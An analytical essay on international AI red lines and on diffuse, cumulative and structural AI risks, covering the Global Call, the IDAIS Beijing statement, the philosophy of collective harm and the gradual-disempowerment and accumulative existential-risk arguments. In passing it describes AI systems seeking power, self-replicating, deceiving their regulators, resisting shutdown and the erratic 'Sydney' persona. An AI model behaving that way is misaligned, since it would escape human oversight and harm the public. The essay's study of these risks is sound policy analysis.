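# Diffuse and cumulative AI risks and the reach of bright-line prohibitions

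## Red lines for AI and the harms they are said to miss

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a specific, non-negotiable prohibition on a use, behaviour or capability of an AI system. Since 2024, scientists and civil-society organisations have pressed states to agree on such prohibitions internationally, using arms control as their model. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines ban certain risks outright, whereas most regulation tries to keep risk within bounds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces AI red lines to arms control, humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints.

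One objection to using red lines at all is that some of the worst harm from AI may involve no forbidden act. It may build up from many decisions that are each lawful and nearly harmless, much as a city's air pollution builds up from the exhaust of many cars.

### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

Lawyers would call a red line a kind of bright-line rule, one whose breach someone can establish from stated facts with little judgement. Examples include a minimum voting age and a numerical cap on a fishery's catch. Such rules are reliable but crude. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a former researcher at a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another complained that as a line became more concrete, it had less to do with the abstract danger behind it, in that case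 runaway self-improvement by AI.

Most of the examples in this debate come from two documents. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is a public appeal from September 2025, and its organisers publish a list of possible lines alongside it. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out of the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), in Beijing. The computer scientists Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Ya-Qin Zhang and Stuart Russell started this series of meetings in October 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

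A red line on uses binds the people who deploy a system. The organisers of the Global Call list delegating nuclear launch authority to AI and using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The rule forbids using the software for these purposes, even though it may be capable of them.

A line on behaviours binds the AI system itself, whatever its user asks for. Under the IDAIS statement, no AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay by supporters of the campaign, uses surveillance to show how such a line differs from a line on uses. A line on uses stops a police force from deploying a surveillance tool in public spaces, while a line on behaviours requires an AI agent to refuse when a householder asks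 it to track the neighbours for security.

A red line on capabilities forbids a system that could perform a prohibited act, even if it never has. The Global Call list includes systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation. The IDAIS signatories would allow no system able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. The written definitions of capabilities and behaviours overlap, because the organisers of the Global Call list self-replication under "behaviours" and explain that word as what AI systems can do. Testing for the two is different, since an evaluator can check a behaviour by watching what a model does but has to find out the most it could do if it tried to check a capability.

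The kind of red line also affects when it is enforced. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell and eight colleagues expect forbidden uses to be penalised after the event, as with most limits on human conduct. For forbidden behaviours, they expect at least some design requirements before release. They say a good red line should be clear, apply everywhere, and concern something obviously unacceptable, so that any violation is a severe harm. They admit that some of their candidates fall short. For instance, whether a chatbot has "advised" on a weapon depends on what its user already knew and intended.

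National law so far mostly limits uses. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules of the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. They found nearly four times as many prohibitions on what an actor does with a system as on what a system can do.

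### What the Global Call and the Beijing statement ask for

The Global Call is four short paragraphs long. Its signatories, who include more than 300 prominent individuals and over 90 organisations, urge governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are operational and robustly enforced. The signatories do not specify the lines, and the organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, state that the campaign endorses no specific prohibition and that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions. The examples are meant to show the kind of boundary the organisers think states could agree on.

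The organisers are more definite about how a treaty would work. It would need a clear list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee it. States would write the prohibitions into national law, license advanced systems and punish violations, while an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check systems from any country. By the end of 2026, the organisers were aiming for a smaller step, either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers to open them. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that, five weeks before the end of that year, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to develop a framework for AI risks within another year.

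The signatories of the Global Call warn of mass unemployment, but none of the organisers' ten example red lines addresses it. The Call's opening paragraph also names engineered pandemics, widespread disinformation, the manipulation of individuals including children, threats to security, and systematic human rights violations. The example lines cover nuclear command, autonomous weapons, surveillance, impersonation of humans, children's safety, mass persuasion, cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that nobody can shut down.

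The Beijing statement is narrower. IDAIS proposed five lines, which it called a "non-exhaustive list": autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and deception. The line on deception protects the other four, since it concerns systems that could consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross one of them. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers. To enforce the lines, they wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to make access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules.

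### Misuse, accident and structural risk

Analysts had a reason to doubt that prohibitions could cover everything well before either document appeared. It comes from how they classify risk.

AI risks were commonly divided into misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they act with malice, such as a fraudster who sends fake audio to trick someone into giving up a password. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that these categories leave a lot out because both focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the machine that malfunctioned. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology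 and punishment for the culpable.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk as a third category alongside misuse and accidents. It is risk from the way a technology changes incentives and institutions. They identify it by asking whether the harm would have been averted if one person had acted differently. A better-motivated individual might have prevented a misuse, and a more careful engineer might have prevented an accident. In a structural case, the level of risk would have stayed roughly the same, because the next person in the same position faces the same pressures. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

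Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. According to a prominent account of the war's origins, interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and states that thought they were defending themselves ended up in a general war. The trains ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. Their first example from AI concerns nuclear deterrence, and they leave open how plausible it is. A state feels secure if it knows that enough of its missiles and submarines would survive an attack for it to strike back. If AI made those forces much easier to track, even a state that did not want war would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, and the fighting that followed might not involve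 AI.

Competition can in turn push states to adopt a technology even when each would prefer restraint. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from machine speed.

The vocabulary varies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes misuse, misalignment (systems that pursue goals people did not want) and "systemic" risk. Its systemic risks are close to structural risks, because they arise from collective dynamics and don't require any single system to behave badly.

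### Diffuse, cumulative and correlated harm

"Structural risk" refers to a kind of cause, regardless of how the harm occurs. In the nuclear case, the harm would be a sudden catastrophe between a few governments. Other terms describe the pattern of the harm.

Diffuse harm comes from many contributors, none of whose acts would count as a serious harm alone. Cumulative harm grows as acts or effects add up over time. In a correlated failure, many systems fail together, or on the same cases, because they share a model, data, a supplier or a design. People often use the three terms loosely for the same worry, but each problem can occur without the others.

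Cumulative harm can come from a single actor. One company's chatbot might have a thousand conversations with a lonely teenager, none of which would alarm a parent who read it, and leave the teenager withdrawn from everyone else. The organisers of the Global Call use the word in this sense when they describe harms to children from AI as cumulative and perhaps not immediately visible. They therefore propose impact assessments before release and continuous monitoring afterwards, in addition to prohibitions.

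Diffuse harm can also happen quickly. If fifty thousand people each asked an AI system to write one objection to a planning proposal on the same weekend, every letter would be legitimate, but the planning office could not read them all by Monday.

Correlated failures can be even more abrupt. Suppose ten hospitals use ten unrelated dosing tools, each of which breaks down on one day in a hundred. If the breakdowns are independent, all ten will practically never fail on the same day. If the hospitals instead share one model with the same fault rate, they all fail together on one day in a hundred. No hospital's tool has become less reliable, so a safety check of each hospital separately would show no change.

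Official systems can easily miss harm that accumulates. Schwab and colleagues examined rules that require companies to report serious AI incidents. In their sample, they found no mechanism for combining related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. They cite an earlier comparison of the EU's and California's rules that found the same gap.

These patterns can combine in an ordinary hospital. Suppose it buys an AI tool that types up consultations, then one the next year that flags suspicious X-rays, and later others that propose doses, order the waiting list and draft discharge letters. It eventually has twenty tools, all approved by regulators, and each purchase was a sensible improvement. The hospital trains its new doctors on the tools, lets manual routines lapse and sets staffing levels for the faster pace. Eventually no clinician on the wards can get through a day without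 the tools, although nobody chose that outcome or can identify the purchase that caused it.

The worry about dependence on AI is that people will lose abilities such as noticing when a recommendation is wrong or carrying on when the system is down. Dependence alone may not be harmful, since hospitals cannot work without electricity either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes overreliance on AI among the risks assessed and describes it as a "gradual erosion of human agency and critical judgment".

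When one hospital does this, the harm is cumulative and the hospital alone causes it. If every hospital in the country does the same, until too few doctors anywhere have the old skills to teach them, the harm is also diffuse. If the hospitals all bought from one supplier, a bad update could stop them all at once.

### The objection in two claims

The objection to red lines makes two claims, one about what rules can do and one about how people read them, and someone can accept either while rejecting the other.

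The claim about rules is that a list of prohibitions cannot cover harms of this sort. Each prohibition describes an act or a system, and an inspector checks one act or system at a time against that description. Each of the hospital's twenty tools passes when checked alone. The strong form of the claim is that this type of rule cannot cover such harms, however long the list. A weaker form is only that the current lists omit them, so better drafting might cover them. The reasoning goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who criticized policy that considers only the last causal step, although they were writing about AI policy in general, years before the campaign for red lines.

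One objection to a list of prohibitions is that readers will assume whatever it omits is acceptable. On this view, the hospital's managers, or the health ministry above them, would see that states had named the intolerable uses of AI and that none of the twenty tools was among them, and would take that as clearance. A passage in the campaign's own literature comes close to this idea. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* says that drafters often make a line testable by marking out behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area in between. The passage is about testing a single line, and the same essay states that red lines are not a complete solution to AI risk. The objection is that officials and companies will still treat anything not prohibited as acceptable.

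A ban on arsenic in food shows why the claims are separate. The ban's wording is enough to establish that it doesn't cover sugar, but finding out whether it leads shoppers to think sugar must be safe requires evidence about shoppers.

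## How permitted acts add up to harm

The claim that a list of prohibitions cannot cover accumulating harm starts from the fact that limiting each actor's contribution does not limit the total. Suppose a rule allows each actor to contribute up to a limit L of something harmful, such as a pollutant. If n actors all go up to the limit, they contribute n × L in total without anyone breaking the rule. The rule does not limit n, so if a regulator halves L while the number of actors triples, the permitted total rises by half.

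A limit on each act is looser than a limit on each actor, because one actor can act many times. A factory that may release no more than ten litres of solvent at once can release ten litres every morning. Repeating an act is even easier with software, because running another copy of an AI system is far cheaper for a company than building another factory.

### Three ways harm can grow

The effect of many small contributions depends on how harm rises with their total. In the simplest case, harm is proportional to the total, so a thousand small contributions do as much harm as one a thousand times the size.

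There may also be no harm until the total crosses a threshold. A bridge that can bear forty tonnes will carry twenty vans of two tonnes each, but a rule barring vehicles over three tonnes doesn't stop thirty of them from driving onto it together.

Finally, two effects can interact and do more harm together than the sum of what each does alone. In the hospital that came to depend on its AI tools, suppose the harm is 1 if staff lose their manual skills but the tools keep running, and also 1 if the tools fail but staff can still work by hand. If the tools fail and nobody can work by hand, patients go untreated and the harm might be 10. Paz (2025) argues more generally in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that AI harms such as discrimination often emerge from models, data practices, incentives and users that may each be unproblematic in isolation, but he offers no data for this.

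These differences affect what an inspector can learn from a single act. When harm is proportional, she can measure the damage from one contribution and multiply by the number of contributions. When there is a threshold, she could watch vans cross the bridge one at a time for a year and find nothing wrong. When effects interact, she would have to examine two acts together, and different regulators may be responsible for them.

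### Two illustrations

The numbers in both examples are invented.

Suppose people make every decision in a sector such as insurance claims. Companies then introduce 1,000 AI deployments, each of which takes over 0.1% of the decisions that people still make. After one deployment people make 99.9% of the decisions, and after two they make 99.9% of 99.9%. After 1,000, their share is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. People lose their majority at the 693rd deployment, although it takes over the same 0.1% of their remaining decisions as every other deployment.

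A rule against any deployment that takes more than 1% of the remaining decisions would stop none of these. Each deployment takes a share of what is left, so later ones take fewer decisions. The thousandth removes only about 0.04% of the original decisions, so an inspector using that measure would judge it the least harmful of the series. The calculation treats all decisions as equally important and assumes that people never take any back.

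In the other illustration, the actors also have a motive. Each of 100 firms gains 3 by adopting an AI system, but each adoption imposes a cost of 0.1 on every firm, including the adopter, perhaps because customers trust the whole industry a little less. Adopting therefore leaves a firm 2.9 better off than holding out, whatever the other 99 do.

| Firms that have adopted | Result for each adopter | Result for each holdout | Total for all 100 firms |
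|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | −0.1 | −7 |
| 30 | 0 | −3 | −210 |
| 99 | −6.9 | −9.9 | −693 |
| 100 | −7 | no holdouts left | −700 |

When every firm has adopted, each has gained 3 and borne a hundred costs of 0.1, which leaves it at minus 7. The last holdout would be at minus 9.9 if it refused and minus 7 if it adopted, so it adopts too. Better information would not help, because a firm that understood the whole table would make the same choice. The harm begins with the first adoption, which brings in 3 and costs the firms 10 in total, though no single firm loses more than 0.1 from it.

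### The tyranny of small decisions

The economist Alfred Kahn called a version of this problem "the tyranny of small decisions" in the title of a 1966 article. When a hundred consumers each choose some option, the market can turn their choices into one large outcome that the same hundred people might not have voted for. Kahn blames "the narrowness of the contexts" in which consumers choose, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016). He observed that businesses make larger decisions than their customers do, and that each of those decisions reflects the combined actions of many customers, who never get to decide on the combined result.

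Kahn's example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. As the environmental scientist William Odum retold it in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982), most residents would have preferred to keep the trains, but they ended the service through many separate decisions to go by car, plane or bus.

Odum thought the same process explained much environmental loss. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared. Nobody planned this loss; landowners and officials converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time. In Florida, each new drainage canal, road, retirement village and well for Miami's drinking water added to the damage to the Everglades. Odum believed the public would probably have chosen to preserve the marshes if asked, but he cites no survey. His argument depends on that guess, because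 if people had wanted development more than the marshes, the small decisions would have produced the result they wanted.

His remedy was to strengthen the bodies that can look at a whole region, such as federal agencies, but he was not hopeful. Those agencies get caught up in their own procedures and leave decisions to lower levels by default, and politicians find it much easier to rule on one tract of land than to plan for a coast.

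### The harmless torturers

Each of Odum's small decisions did some visible damage, if only to a few acres. The case is harder when no single contribution has a noticeable effect. The philosopher Derek Parfit invented the standard example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each with his own victim. In what Parfit calls the Bad Old Days, each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. If an act is wrong only when someone can notice its effect, none of the torturers does wrong. Parfit calls the same conclusion about the Bad Old Days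 absurd, and he holds that each torturer acts just as wrongly under the new method.

Parfit considers two explanations. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer inflicts a thousand tiny harms that add up to a large one. The other is that an act may be wrong even if it harms no one, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Parfit was inclined to believe the first but recommended the second because it is less controversial.

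Real cases exist, though they are less tidy. Shrader-Frechette's *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (1987) points to the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal, where many people besides the dead and the sick suffered slight, allegedly imperceptible effects. Parfit's own everyday example is a commuter who saves time by driving but delays a thousand other people by two seconds each. Nobody would complain about a two-second delay, but the delays add up to more than half an hour.

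Parfit makes a similar point about small risks, which bears on rules with a threshold. Suppose nuclear engineers ignored any chance of catastrophe of one in a million or less, and every reactor component had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. With enough reactors and components, operators would soon have run that risk a million times. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by then is about 63%, even though every component met the standard.

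### Must some act make a difference?

Shelly Kagan argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that whenever many acts together cause harm, at least one of them must make a difference that matters.

He thought most everyday examples contain a hidden trigger. Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer has a 1 in 25 chance of belonging to a group of buyers whose size triggers another order, in which case 25 more chickens suffer. The expected harm of buying one chicken is therefore one chicken's suffering. More generally, if n acts together do harm B and good g, each has an expected harm of B/n and an expected good of g/n. If B exceeds g, each act does more harm than good on average.

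In the remaining case, the torturers, there seems to be no trigger. Kagan imagines one victim wired to a machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. When asked whether he is in pain, the victim answers no with every switch off and yes with all of them on. If every setting felt exactly like the one before it, he would answer no at every step, including the thousandth. He answers yes there, so at least one switch must change how he feels. The change may be very slight. He might, for example, report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten, and he might miss the difference if he compared only those two settings.

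Julia Nefsky objected, in a reply published the same year, that Kagan had dismissed an old puzzle too quickly. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. Similarly, the victim has to change his answer at some point, but perhaps only because the word "pain" has a blurred boundary, and not because any single switch made him feel worse. Kagan had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that the victim is reporting directly on his own experience, so a change in the report shows a change in the experience. Much of the disagreement is about whether that inference is sound.

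Nefsky also doubted that overfishing must have a precise triggering point. Richard Chappell replied in the blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few trigger large changes, and that the expected harm is much the same in both cases. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) concludes that Nefsky found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but did not show that its conclusion is false. A more recent paper, *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, considers cases with no sharp cutoff, where there may be no fact about whether a given total is harmful.

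Kagan's account seems to fit the fish example better than the loss of human control. A fish stock either replenishes itself or fails to, so there is a tipping point, though it is hard to find because weather and luck affect where it lies. In the insurance example, the share of decisions made by people falls from 100% to 37%, and it would be odd to insist that one particular deployment ended human control of the sector.

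### What a rule-maker can do under each view

If Kagan is right, each act carries some expected harm, and a regulator could in principle charge for it. In the 100-firm example, each adoption costs the other 99 firms a total of 9.9. A levy of 9.9 would make adopters pay for that harm, and any levy above 2.9 would stop them from adopting. But the regulator has to add up the effects on every firm. If she checks only whether an adoption seriously harms any single firm, she finds a cost of 0.1 to each and approves it.

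A regulator may also need to know the total. Kagan's calculation assumes that the buyer doesn't know how many chickens other people are buying. If he knew that 66 others would sell that day, he could buy the 67th without causing any harm, because the butcher reorders at 50 and 75. A regulator who knows that the total is far below a threshold can allow more, and one who knows it is close should be stricter than the average harm per act would warrant. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects the appeal to expected consequences that Kagan and others make. If he is right, a levy based on expected harm loses its justification even in some cases with a trigger.

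If Nefsky is right, some acts do no harm of their own, and the harm a single act does cannot justify any value of L, however low. The rule-maker then has to address the set of acts. She could limit the total, or forbid each act because of the set it belongs to, as Parfit's principle suggests. Any limit she picks will be partly arbitrary, since nothing important happens when the human share of decisions falls from 40% to 39%. A minimum voting age is arbitrary in the same way, and legislatures set one because they need a line somewhere between infancy and adulthood.

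In Parfit's account of the torturers, each acts wrongly if he knows the facts and believes that enough others will act too. A company that doesn't know how many others are deploying similar systems could therefore plead ignorance, though publishing a running total of deployments would weaken that excuse.

Nefsky returns to the question in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), where she calls it "the problem of collective impact". Her solution is that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if it cannot make a difference to it. A legislature can limit a total before philosophers settle this, because both sides agree that the acts together do harm. They disagree about what to tell the individual who asks why his own act should count.

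### When a limit on each act is enough

A limit on each act can work if the rule-maker knows how many people will act and can stop that number from growing. Kagan describes a village on a small lake where the fish can sustain their numbers as long as each fisher keeps to a fixed catch. Suppose the lake can replace 4,000 fish a year and forty people fish there. A limit of 100 fish each protects the stock. If forty more people move to the village and keep to the same limit, the yearly catch will rise to 8,000. The village must either close the lake to newcomers or recalculate the limit whenever someone arrives, and recalculating means dividing a fixed total among more people.

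Having few actors helps even if nobody has worked out the right limit. If the example had 20 firms instead of 100, with the same gain and the same cost, universal adoption would leave every firm 1 better off. Harm is also easier to notice when few people are involved. Parfit thought common-sense morality worked best in small communities because someone who does a lot of harm in total there must hurt at least one person badly enough to be resented.

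The case for limiting the size of each act is strongest when most of the harm comes from large acts. If harm grows with the square of an act's size, one act of size 10 does 100 units of harm, while ten acts of size 1 do 10 in total. A limit of 1 would cut that harm by nine-tenths even if people split every large act into small ones. When harm is proportional to the total size of the acts, splitting them evades the limit without reducing the harm. Several of the Global Call's examples concern harm from large acts. One nuclear launch ordered by an AI system could do more damage than thousands of minor infractions, so a rule that prevents each such launch prevents nearly all of the harm it is meant to address.

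## Gradual loss of human influence

In the insurance example, people lost most of their influence over one sector through many small deployments. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government at once in much the same way. It would be enough for companies, officials and consumers to keep choosing AI over a person whenever it does the job better or more cheaply. No AI system would have to seize power or disobey its owner.

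Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
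4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse. A company can spend its profits on lobbying, for example, and win laws that raise its profits.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may struggle even to survive.

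A version for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning had a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

### Why it matters that people are needed

Kulveit and colleagues call a system aligned to the extent that it satisfies what people want. Explicit alignment comes from people deliberately steering the system, such as by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment comes from the system's dependence on people. For example, an employer has to pay its staff enough that they turn up, whether or not it cares about them. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

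In their economic example, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because somebody pays her for her own work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, so people could move into other work. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work, there may be little other work to move into, and wages will no longer be households' main source of income.

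Harmful ideas have been limited by their need for people to spread them, since a movement that ruined its followers tended to run out of them. AI systems can now write, recommend and respond to material themselves, so a harmful idea might keep spreading without many human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", the volatile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company. They acknowledge that Sydney did little actual harm.

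Governments have needed taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Kulveit and colleagues attribute part of the growth of public education and voting rights to this dependence, because states had to offer something in return for skilled workers and willing soldiers.

### How the tax loop works

The figures in this example are invented. A government raises 100 in tax, of which 75 comes from wages and 25 from company profits.

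Firms then begin to replace workers with AI. Employing a person means paying payroll taxes and at least the minimum wage, and following safety rules, while an AI system has few equivalent costs. Any firm that keeps its staff out of principle risks losing business to firms that don't, so each firm has a reason to replace workers too, as with the 100 firms in the earlier table.

Suppose revenue from taxes on wages then falls to 25 while revenue from taxes on profits rises to 95. The treasury now collects 120, so the finance minister has more to spend than before, but workers supply only 21% of the revenue, down from 75%.

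The government used to recover some of the cost of schools and clinics through the taxes of healthy, skilled workers. After this change, a new power station for data centres does more for the budget than a new school. The treasury no longer depends on education, though ministers may still care about it.

Finally, citizens lose leverage over AI policy. A general strike would once have cut off most of the government's income, but now it threatens only about a fifth. The companies also have larger profits to spend on lobbying. If voters demand limits on replacing workers, agreeing would reduce the government's main source of revenue. If ministers refuse, more firms replace workers and the loop starts again.

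The least certain step in the argument is that governments respond less to their citizens when they depend less on taxing them, since citizens can vote regardless of how much tax they pay. Kulveit and colleagues support this step with the example of rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income and tend to answer less to their citizens. Norway is one exception. It has earned large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil, and it still taxes wages.

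### Losing influence while growing richer

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer but control a shrinking share of what happens. Economic growth could look excellent throughout. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose communities have little influence over the states around them.

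In absolute disempowerment, people cannot reliably meet their basic needs. Companies run by AI might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, so that housing and food become unaffordable while entertainment costs almost nothing. This could happen even while the economy as a whole is growing.

Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would relieve the poverty, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from one system to another. Similarly, a government that regulates culture to protect people from manipulative AI media gains power over what they read and hear. Giving voters more direct control over the government also gives more control to anyone who can manipulate the voters.

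Redistribution still helps, since a household with an income from the state is better off than one with no income. But the payments are only as secure as the institutions behind them, and those institutions may be under the same pressure.

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy. Researchers would measure how much influence people have, and governments would limit the influence of AI, for example by taxing the revenue it generates. Faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent individual citizens would strengthen human influence. The fourth remedy is basic research on how to keep a whole civilisation of people and AI systems in line with human interests. Kulveit and colleagues expect the limits on AI to work "mostly as stopgaps", because companies will try harder to get round a limit the more money it costs them, and countries that hold back may lose ground to those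 that don't. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence.

### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another slow route to catastrophe, in which a series of smaller harms weakens society until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She calls this the accumulative hypothesis. Writers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse) usually picture a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine.

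Her "perfect storm" scenario is set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks. Governments of every kind watch their citizens, who have begun to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, people riot, and nobody can organise a response because nobody trusts official information. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

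Kasirzadeh's path ends with a specific event that survivors could identify, but the path that Kulveit and colleagues describe may have no such event. Shops could stay open and elections could take place on schedule long after election results had stopped affecting much.

Part of her thought experiment works against her hypothesis. She argues that once society is fragile enough, even a modest disturbance could bring it down. But a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents is not modest, and might devastate a healthy society too. A smaller trigger would have better tested whether the earlier damage mattered.

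She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local crisis spreads quickly, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence that crises spread but weaker evidence that they cause permanent collapse, since the world's economies and supply chains resumed afterwards. She also considers the objection that accumulating harms are too complex to predict. She agrees that they are complex, and argues that this is a reason for better monitoring and computer simulations. Until someone runs those simulations, her hypothesis describes a possible mechanism but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

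### Would owners, voters or AI advisers keep control?

The most direct economic objection is that AI systems belong to people. The podcast host Rob Wiblin raised it in an interview about gradual disempowerment. If people own all the AI, they receive all its profits, so humanity as a whole loses no income.

Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by Millidge, who argued in 2025 that owning capital does not preserve anyone's power through a period of rapid growth. The English landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Those entrepreneurs were people too, so the example shows that one group of owners can lose out to another, not that all owners can lose out to machines. The economists Korinek and Stiglitz, whom Kulveit and colleagues also cite, considered a worse case in which people become too weak to defend their property rights.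 Shares are worth something only while courts and police enforce ownership, so owners depend on the state for their security, and the tax loop puts the state's need for them in doubt.

The many people who own no shares could lose their influence even if humanity's total income rose. If a few owners controlled most of the AI, the result would be an extreme concentration of power in human hands, which is a different danger. The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* includes a guess that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues quote a far more pessimistic guess by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Both are personal judgements, and the wide gap between them suggests that very little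 is known about the likelihood.

A majority of voters could still vote to tax AI companies or slow the replacement of workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less. Politicians might rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain existing ones, while automated police could predict protests and break them up. This part of their argument is conjecture. It is more persuasive about a late stage, when officials already depend on AI for most of their work, than about an early one, when a determined parliament could still change course.

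A third hope is that AI would help people keep control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that human decision-makers are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. A well-aligned AI system might do better on every count and give people more effective control over their situation, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* claimed that corrigible AI, roughly AI that lets people correct it, would solve the problem, but noted that researchers use the word "corrigible" in different senses.

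Kulveit and colleagues answer that humans can gradually lose influence over society even if every AI system does what its user wants. An obedient AI will help a company lobby against regulation or a ministry cut staff. Wiblin's guest similarly argued that competition creates a race to the bottom even if each personal assistant is perfectly aligned with its owner. A citizen's AI adviser could accurately tell her that her government no longer needs her support, but knowing this would not restore her leverage. Kulveit and colleagues do include AI delegates for ordinary people among their proposed remedies, but the two sides disagree about whether such delegates would be enough.

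### Would society correct itself?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks why people could not deal with these problems as they appear. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, develops this question into a full critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. He says their scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each harm makes the next one worse, and leave out the opposite kind, in which a harm provokes a reaction that limits it.

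Jedlička thinks the missing reaction is social conflict. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, people have gone on hunger strike against AI development and tried to poison training data, and American screenwriters used a strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. He expects the spread of AI to create opposing political camps of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it. Highly skilled professionals who lose their jobs may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

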